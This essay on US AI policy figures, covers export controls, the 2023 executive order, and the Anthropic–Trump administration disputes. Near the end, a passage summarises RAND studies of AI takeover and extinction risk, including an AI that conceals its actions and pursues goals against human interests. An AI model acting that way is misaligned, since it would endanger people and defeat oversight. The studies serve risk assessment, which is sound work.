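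These two gifts make up the $16 million in Cruz's letter. The foundation later gave $2.5 million, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research 2024*, and $6 million for RAND's technology and security centre, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center*. The total was $24.5 million. The 2023 gifts came to less than 5 per cent of RAND's annual revenue, but they were more important than that share suggests, because Matheny could direct the money himself and he put much of it into the field that the order dealt with.

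Cruz also said that Matheny was a member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's board but have no financial stake in it. He cited an announcement from September 2023. Matheny had left the trust that December, nine months before the letter, but he was a trustee when Biden signed the order, so it was fair to ask about the conflict of interest. Cruz was wrong to call Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies". Its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna, although Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic.

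The grants, the trusteeship and Matheny's public proposals are well documented. RAND and Politico agree that RAND contributed to the order but differ on how much. Cruz's further claim, that RAND's ties to AI companies explain its work on the order, is an inference. In March 2023, the month before the foundation's first gift, Matheny had already called for tracking AI hardware, and he had worried about dangerous technology for most of his career. The order's match with Alstott's testimony is also weak evidence of who influenced whom. By September the White House may already have had a draft, and a RAND official who had worked on it could have publicly recommended what it already contained.

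Cruz's strongest charge was that the order let the government decide what Americans could see and say. The order's text gives this little support. Companies had to report test results but did not have to pass any test. The provisions closest to his concern covered tools that could "influence real or virtual events" and ways of labelling AI-generated content. He also said the order protected established AI companies, but its reporting duties applied to the developers with the most compute and exempted smaller ones.

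Cruz gave RAND two weeks to explain its role and list the staff involved. RAND does not appear to have replied publicly. Advising the government is RAND's main business. Its general defence, in a note to Matheny's Senate testimony, is that it screens projects for conflicts of interest and discloses who paid for its published research. But that disclosure policy does not cover a draft sent privately to the White House, so the public would not have learned from it who had helped write the order or who had paid for their time.

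### Buchanan as special adviser

Buchanan was the White House special adviser on AI from June 2023 to January 2025, according to Legal Tech News' *The Race for AI Supremacy Is Fundamentally About National Security* (2025). He described much of the work in an interview with the Washington AI Network (June 2024). The heads of the leading AI companies had come to the White House in May 2023, and in July they voluntarily committed to having independent experts try to break their systems before release, testing for security risks and bias, and publishing reports on what the systems could do. By June 2024, fifteen companies had signed up.

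The commitments were promises to the public, and Buchanan cited the long test reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic published as evidence that the companies were keeping their promises. The order also legally required companies to give the government more detailed results. Buchanan said the order "doesn't limit what they can develop".

The order also led to the AI Safety Institute, a group of technical specialists inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's standards agency. The institute could not compel companies to do anything, but it wrote guidance on testing that BIS would use to decide which questions companies had to answer under the Defense Production Act.

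Companies could also ask the institute to test their models before release. Buchanan told an audience in December 2024 that OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to do this. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, published the interview as *International AI Policy* (2024). Employees at AI companies had told him that they knew little about biology and welcomed help from government experts. This gave the companies a practical reason to cooperate, although they could stop at any time.

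Hiring went better than Buchanan had expected. By June 2024 agencies had recruited hundreds of AI specialists, helped by a website that listed all the government's AI jobs. The administration was also trying to use AI for security, and in August 2023 it announced the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA for systems that find and repair software flaws automatically. The 2023 order then required the defence and homeland security departments to try AI on flaws in the government's own software.

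Buchanan also took part in talks with Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024, which followed from a meeting between Biden and Xi Jinping. He called the talks candid and constructive, and said they had not changed the chip controls.

#### His case for a light touch

In office Buchanan argued that safety rules help a technology develop: "you can go faster when you go safer." His main example, in the CSIS interview, was the early railways, where accidents were common until companies and the government agreed on safety standards, and then trains became safer and faster. He described the administration's approach to AI as a light touch and stressed that it had issued no AI regulation.

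The railway example supports binding rules at least as well as voluntary ones, because Congress made air brakes and automatic couplers compulsory on American trains in 1893. "No regulation" was also not quite accurate, since the order compelled companies to hand over test results. Buchanan gave a fuller account in an early 2024 interview, The Cipher Brief's *White House Top AI Advisor on Disinformation, China Threats*. He said existing regulators would handle AI in fields such as health care and housing, where anything illegal without AI was still illegal with it. For the most powerful general systems, he said, the administration would combine the institute's voluntary standards with compulsory reporting.

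Buchanan acknowledged that the White House had no legal authority to make companies tell the public what data they had used, to require labels on AI-generated images or to demand stronger security. He said that private companies bore much of the burden of defending themselves against theft, Matheny's greatest worry, and probably did not want government staff inside their systems. Going further would have required legislation, but Congress passed little on AI while Buchanan was adviser.

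Buchanan often said that agencies had completed every task in the order on time. One of those tasks was a memorandum on AI and national security, which he said in June 2024 was due on 26 July. Biden did not issue it until late October. Buchanan's claim is still defensible, because the order's deadline was for sending the president a proposed text, not for publishing the final one.

### The security memorandum and the worldwide chip rule

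Buchanan thought the government needed the memorandum because private companies, rather than the government, were paying for frontier models. The government had paid for the early development of nuclear weapons, space technology and the internet, so its own people understood them. Defence officials who had used older kinds of AI for years could easily miss how much had changed. CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* quotes the memorandum's definition of a frontier model: a general-purpose system "near the cutting-edge of performance" on public tests or similar measures.

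Tech Policy Press' *White House AI Memo Promises to Balance National Security Interests* summarises the memorandum's three aims as leading the world in safe AI, using it for national security with safeguards, and building international rules. The memorandum also told agencies to protect AI companies from foreign interference. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, noted in its *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024) that the memorandum made the AI Safety Institute the government's main point of contact with the industry.

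The 2023 order had assigned the drafting jointly to the national security adviser and a deputy chief of staff. That brought the work into the NSC, where Chhabra coordinated policy on AI and semiconductors. He was also responsible for export controls, including the administration's last major chip rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025.

BIS had until then concentrated on keeping chips out of China. It announced the new rule in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025). The rule extended licensing to most of the world and for the first time covered the weights of some closed models. Officials feared that Chinese companies would get chips through other countries. A month before the announcement, Buchanan had said the government wanted to know where chips were going, who was using them and probably how many there were.

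Close allies could buy advanced chips freely. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that buyers elsewhere who had not passed a special security review could get up to 50,000 advanced chips per country. A government that signed an agreement with Washington on export controls, energy and security could double its country's limit to 100,000. If the chips were H100s, the higher limit would roughly equal one cluster at the 2023 order's reporting threshold.

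Nvidia called the rule "sweeping overreach", according to Defense One's *New AI-export rule aims to ease sales to allies* (2025). Sullivan replied that agencies had worked on it for eight months and listened to companies throughout, Export Compliance Daily reported. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, conceded that "no rule is perfect". The companies had reason to complain, because the administration was restricting sales to dozens of countries that posed no military threat, a week before it left office. The case for the rule was that controls on China alone could not stop chips from being resold or rented elsewhere. Chinese developers later used data centres in South-East Asia, which showed that this danger was real.

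The next day, Biden signed an order to speed up the building of data centres and power supplies on federal land. Chhabra told reporters that the country needed both so that the most powerful models "continue to be trained and stored securely here", The Express Tribune reported. The order complemented the chip rule, which limited how much AI infrastructure other countries could build with American chips.

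### What lasted after January 2025

President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, which ended its reporting duties. The AI Diffusion Rule hardly took effect, because BIS gave up enforcing it two days before companies had to start complying with its main requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). In July Trump replaced Biden's order on data centres with his own, which kept the aim of building them faster.

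Buchanan had predicted in December 2024 that there would be "far more continuity than not continuity". He was right about data centres. He was only partly right about chips, because the Trump administration kept controls on sales to China but eased licensing for advanced chips such as Nvidia's H200 in January 2026, as Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) records. He was wrong about the reporting duties, the only part of the 2023 order that required AI companies to tell the government about their most powerful models.

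Voluntary testing continued under the Trump administration, which renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. A year later, in *CAISI Letter* (2026), the office of Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, praised the centre's work with leading AI companies and its research on security flaws in Chinese models. The letter also cited a *Wall Street Journal* report from that month that the White House was reining in the centre.

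## 2025 and 2026: Anthropic, Johns Hopkins and RAND

Chhabra and Buchanan left the White House in January 2025. Within months, Chhabra had joined Anthropic's staff and Buchanan was advising the company alongside a post at Johns Hopkins. Matheny stayed at RAND.

### Chhabra and the three contests with China

Chhabra became Anthropic's head of national security policy, the job he held when he submitted his testimony to the Senate in December 2025. In it Chhabra divided the AI rivalry with China into three contests:

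- building the most capable models, which takes energy, talent and compute;
- spreading a country's chips, data centres, models and applications around the world;
- putting AI to use at home, especially in the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

He thought the United States led in AI models but could still lose to China in putting them to use. In 2024 China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity, over ten times what the United States added, and its shipbuilding capacity was more than 200 times as large. Of the three ingredients of a frontier model, China clearly lagged only in compute, so his strategy depended heavily on chip controls.

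His figures for that lag look high. He wrote that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that companies probably made around a hundred times as many of them. Together, these imply a 400-fold gap in total compute, whereas the estimated gap between Nvidia and Huawei for 2026 is about 25-fold. The two gaps cover different years and companies, but that probably explains only part of the difference.

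In his September 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Chhabra said he expected "transformative capabilities over the next three years". He said people should discount such forecasts, but that even a 60 or 70 per cent chance should change national strategy. His evidence came mostly from Anthropic, whose engineers used its coding model for about 90 per cent of their tasks. A company demonstration suggested that someone could spend less than fifty cents on AI to repeat the 2017 Equifax breach, in which hackers stole the records of about 147 million people.

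His case for strict controls depends on that date. If transformative AI arrives by 2028, holding back Chinese chipmaking for a few years covers the period that matters most. If it takes fifteen years, China may have its own advanced chips by then, and American companies will have given up sales for much less benefit. Chhabra also worried that the United States was not preparing its factories for what AI might make possible and could run out of munitions within weeks of a war starting.

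### What Chhabra asked the Senate to do

Chhabra made four recommendations:

1. Keep Nvidia's Blackwell chips, its most advanced, out of China, and refuse to sell chips of the H200 class as well.
2. Extend countrywide bans on chipmaking equipment, cut off parts and servicing for Chinese factories, and stop American chip factories from using Chinese tools.
3. Stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips through the cloud or reaching American frontier models through foreign subsidiaries.
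4. Agree with allies on voluntary standards for "trusted AI", beginning with tests before release and published results.

The Trump administration went against the first within weeks, when it began to consider licences for the H200. Its November 2026 rule on remote access adopted part of the third.

Under the fourth recommendation, Chhabra listed risks of Chinese models, including censorship, political bias and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. He complained that leading Chinese developers do not usually publish their tests for misalignment or explain how they stop people from using their models for biological weapons and cyberattacks.

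But his main example of misuse involved an American model. In September 2025 Anthropic caught hackers using its Claude Code tool against about thirty organisations, and it believed they were working for the Chinese state. Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and people stepped in only for the main decisions. Persuading allies to avoid Chinese AI would not have prevented that attack. Anthropic already published its own safety tests, and that did not prevent it either.

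#### The ban on Chinese-owned customers

Anthropic did not sell Claude in China, but Chinese companies could buy access through subsidiaries in other countries. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere whose majority owners have their headquarters in China or another restricted country.

Chhabra gave several reasons. Chinese law can compel companies to share data with the intelligence services, and Chinese companies could use Claude to build products that compete with American ones. Heavy use also made distillation harder to detect. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2025), wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that the company was giving up significant short-term revenue.

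Several of Chhabra's recommendations would also help Anthropic's business. He wanted Congress and the administration to consider similar limits for the whole industry, which would stop competitors from serving the customers Anthropic had turned away. He expected the trusted AI standards to produce "a stronger preference for transparent American AI models", and Anthropic sells such models. Chip controls hold back Chinese competitors and leave more chips for American buyers. The equipment controls help the company least directly.

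Chhabra had worked on chip controls for years before he joined Anthropic, so his views can't have come from self-interest, though the company's own self-interest may be part of why it wanted him.

#### The disputes of 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic left the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association whose members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia. The association had lobbied against three export bills that Anthropic supported, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress time to review sales of sensitive chips to rival countries, the MATCH Act would press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act would require companies to track their chips. Chhabra had asked for similar measures on chips and equipment, though Axios did not name him.

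Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about its own models. According to an expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026), the Pentagon accepted the company's limits on how it could use Claude when it awarded a $200 million contract in July 2025, but changed its approach to contractors in January 2026. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon also labelled the company a supply chain risk. Applying that measure to an American company was a marked departure, according to the Oxford comment.

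A federal judge, Rita Lin, granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction. She rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand a company a saboteur for disagreeing with it, as quoted in Axios' *AI+ Government*. A parallel case continued in Washington, where former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials urged the full appeals court to rehear Anthropic's challenge, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

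The administration had also restricted two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In June, Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump says he no longer views Anthropic as a national security threat* that Trump might ease those restrictions. Chhabra's role in these disputes is unclear.

### Buchanan between university and industry

Buchanan became the Dmitri Alperovitch Assistant Professor at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies, according to *Ben Buchanan*, a profile from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where he spoke in January 2026.

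When the journalist Ezra Klein interviewed Buchanan in March 2025, he told listeners that the big AI companies were not paying Buchanan. By the end of May, Buchanan was advising Anthropic on safety and other matters, Albergotti (2025) reported in the Semafor article *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*. Late that year Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he did "some advising" for Anthropic and for other AI and cybersecurity companies. Neither Buchanan nor Albergotti said whether the work was paid.

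#### The approach of AGI

In the interview with Klein, *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (The Ezra Klein Show, 2025), Buchanan discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do almost any mental task a person can. He dislikes the term. He doubted that AI would quite meet the definition within four years, but expected something close to it, probably before Trump's presidency ends in January 2029. He based this on trends he had followed in the White House.

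Klein asked whether cutting China off from chips had made it a more dangerous rival. Buchanan, who had studied as an academic how countries misread each other's defensive moves, accepted that some of that misreading was happening. But he did not think refusing to sell a country the most advanced technology amounted to declaring a cold war. He wanted the United States to use its lead to work on safety and coordination, possibly with China, instead of rushing ahead.

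Klein also complained that people who predict an enormous change become vague when asked what to do about it. On jobs, Buchanan largely conceded the point. He said the White House had discussed the question with economists but that any serious response needed Congress, and he shared Klein's dissatisfaction with answers such as retraining. He argued, though, that someone can see a technology coming without having a detailed plan for 2027. That is reasonable for a forecaster, but less so for an administration that had spent two years on AI policy and left its successor few proposals on jobs.

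#### Tanks and the use of time

By late 2025 Buchanan was putting more weight on military use. He told ChinaTalk that a country gets "zero points" if it wastes the time it gains from a compute lead. He compared AI to the tank, which Britain and France invented during the First World War. But Germany worked out how to use tanks and overran France in 1940. Buchanan feared that American companies would invent the most powerful AI while another country learned to fight with it. He wanted someone to do for AI what Admiral Hyman Rickover did for nuclear propulsion in the US Navy.

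In 1940 France and its allies had more tanks than Germany, which supports his argument more strongly than he claimed. It also limits the case for chip controls, because the side with more hardware lost.

His two uses for the lead compete for the same time. The armed forces adopt AI more slowly while the government tests systems and talks to China, and a government afraid of repeating 1940 will be tempted to skip the tests. By the end of 2026 Chinese models were only months behind, which left little time for both.

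#### Cyber defence and regulation

Buchanan was more hopeful about cybersecurity. AI that finds software flaws quickly helps attackers, but developers could use the same AI to find and fix flaws before releasing a program, which would leave attackers much less to exploit. He expected a dangerous period first. He worried most about old systems, such as those that run power grids, because their owners seldom update them, whereas phones install security fixes regularly.

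The argument depends on people using the tools. Buchanan pointed out that good practice would already solve many security problems if enough organisations followed it. AI could make flaws easier to find and fix, but someone would still have to install the fixes.

He thought government regulation should deal with rare disasters that no company has enough reason to prevent, such as bioterrorism and major cyberattacks. He still defended the reporting requirements in the 2023 executive order, and said one chief executive had estimated that complying would take one employee about a working day a year. He did not want the government to tell companies what political views their models should express. He told Klein that the Trump administration would have to decide whether to make voluntary safety testing compulsory, but did not say what he would choose.

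### RAND's work on AGI and extinction

Under Matheny, RAND studied AGI and the extinction risks he had written about in 2007. The RAND researchers Jim Mitre and Joel Predd (2025) wrote in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* that AGI could produce a decisive new weapon, shift the balance of power between countries, help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, act on its own against human interests, or make the world less stable as countries raced to develop it.

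Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon (2025), also of RAND, asked in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* whether AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. They found that this would be extremely hard in each case but could not rule it out. An AI system would need to have extinction as a goal, control important physical systems, keep running without people to maintain it, and hide what it was doing. A government can use this list to watch for each ability separately. Matheny may weigh the dangers differently from the researchers.

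### Where the three disagree

Matheny's positions in this comparison come from his 2023 Senate testimony, so they are two years older than the others', and he may have changed his mind since.

| | Chhabra, 2025 | Buchanan, 2025 | Matheny, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Transformative AI by about September 2028 | Something close to AGI, probably by January 2029 | AI already advancing faster than security agencies could change |
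| Main danger | China matching or overtaking the United States in AI | Rivals making better military use of AI; bioterrorism and cyberattacks | Biological and cyber weapons made with AI, probably using a stolen American model or American technology |
| China | Deny it chips, equipment and American models | Keep the compute lead and use the time it buys; stay open to talks on safety | Keep the lead and protect models from theft |
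| Regulation | Binding limits on exports and foreign customers; voluntary safety standards | Compulsory reporting of safety tests; no rules on political speech | Licensing, with power to stop the free release of powerful models |

All three want the United States to stay ahead of China, but they would regulate different companies. The binding rules Chhabra favors apply mainly to companies that make chips and equipment, and to AI companies with Chinese customers. Those Matheny favored would have applied to every developer of powerful models, including Anthropic. Buchanan's position is between theirs, and it barely changed after he began advising Anthropic, since he had already defended both light regulation and compulsory reporting while in office.

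RAND's researchers and Chhabra also differ on misaligned AI. The researchers treated AI that acts against human interests as a security problem in its own right, whoever builds it, while Chhabra raised misalignment in his testimony mainly as a reason to distrust Chinese models. The hearing's focus on China partly explains this, but a senator who read only his statement could conclude that American models do not have the problem.

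### Sacks and the "Biden AI team"

Anthropic's hiring angered the Trump administration. According to Albergotti, officials at a White House meeting in the spring of 2025 complained about Chhabra and Elizabeth Kelly, the former director of the AI Safety Institute. Buchanan had helped design the AI Diffusion Rule, and he opposed the administration's deal to send advanced chips to Gulf states.

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, made the best-known attack that October. He accused Anthropic on X of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means companies shaping regulation to suit themselves, often by making it too costly for new competitors to enter the market. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a wave of state AI laws that he said was hurting start-ups.

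Sacks brought the former officials into the dispute on 1 March 2026, two days after Trump's order against Anthropic. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had said in 2024 that Biden officials planned to let only two or three large companies develop AI. Sacks agreed in a post and added, "guess where those Biden AI staffers went to work". The campaign site MRC Free Speech America (2026) reproduced the post. The site later reported that Sacks had criticised Anthropic for hiring the "Biden AI team".

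On a podcast on 27 March, Sacks said Anthropic wanted to require companies to get Washington's permission to release models or to sell chips anywhere in the world. He acknowledged that its motives might be ideological, but argued that the requirement would still protect large companies from new ones.

#### The replies

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the October attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week after the post, Amodei wrote a longer response, saying that every major AI company hires policy experts from both parties and that Anthropic chose people for their expertise, integrity and competence. He also defended SB 53, a California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures. The law exempts companies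 with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption.

Buchanan had already answered Andreessen in his interview with Klein. He had met Andreessen once, and said the administration wanted competition, citing parts of the 2023 executive order and its rules for buying AI. He acknowledged that the cost of compute pushes the industry towards big companies anyway. He also said the leading AI companies had not known that the order would make them share their test results, and that some disliked it. If so, that requirement was a poor example of regulatory capture, though Buchanan was defending his own policy.

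Anthropic did recruit Republicans. In August 2025 it announced an advisory council whose members included Roy Blunt, a former Republican senator (Anthropic, 2025). Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, joined its board in February 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* (2026). The company also looked for a Republican to lead its government relations, which Varnham O'Regan, in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach*, described as a shift after the earlier hires had annoyed Trump officials.

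Sacks was right that former Biden officials joined Anthropic soon after leaving government. That does not show why Anthropic hired them, and its hiring of Republicans does not show that its policies are good for competition. The policies are better evidence. SB 53 is a weak example of capture, because its costs fall on Anthropic and its largest competitors. The charge is stronger on chips, where Anthropic favours licensing that may also benefit it, but export controls restrict foreign buyers and do not stop an American start-up from buying chips at home. Sacks's description of a permission system for models fits Matheny's 2023 proposal better than anything Chhabra asked of the Senate.

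The argument resumed in August 2026, when Sacks said Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that license American drivers. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei had defended Anthropic's approach to regulation in a long post on X. That month the company also put Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had worked in Barack Obama's White House, in charge of its relations with governments, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*.
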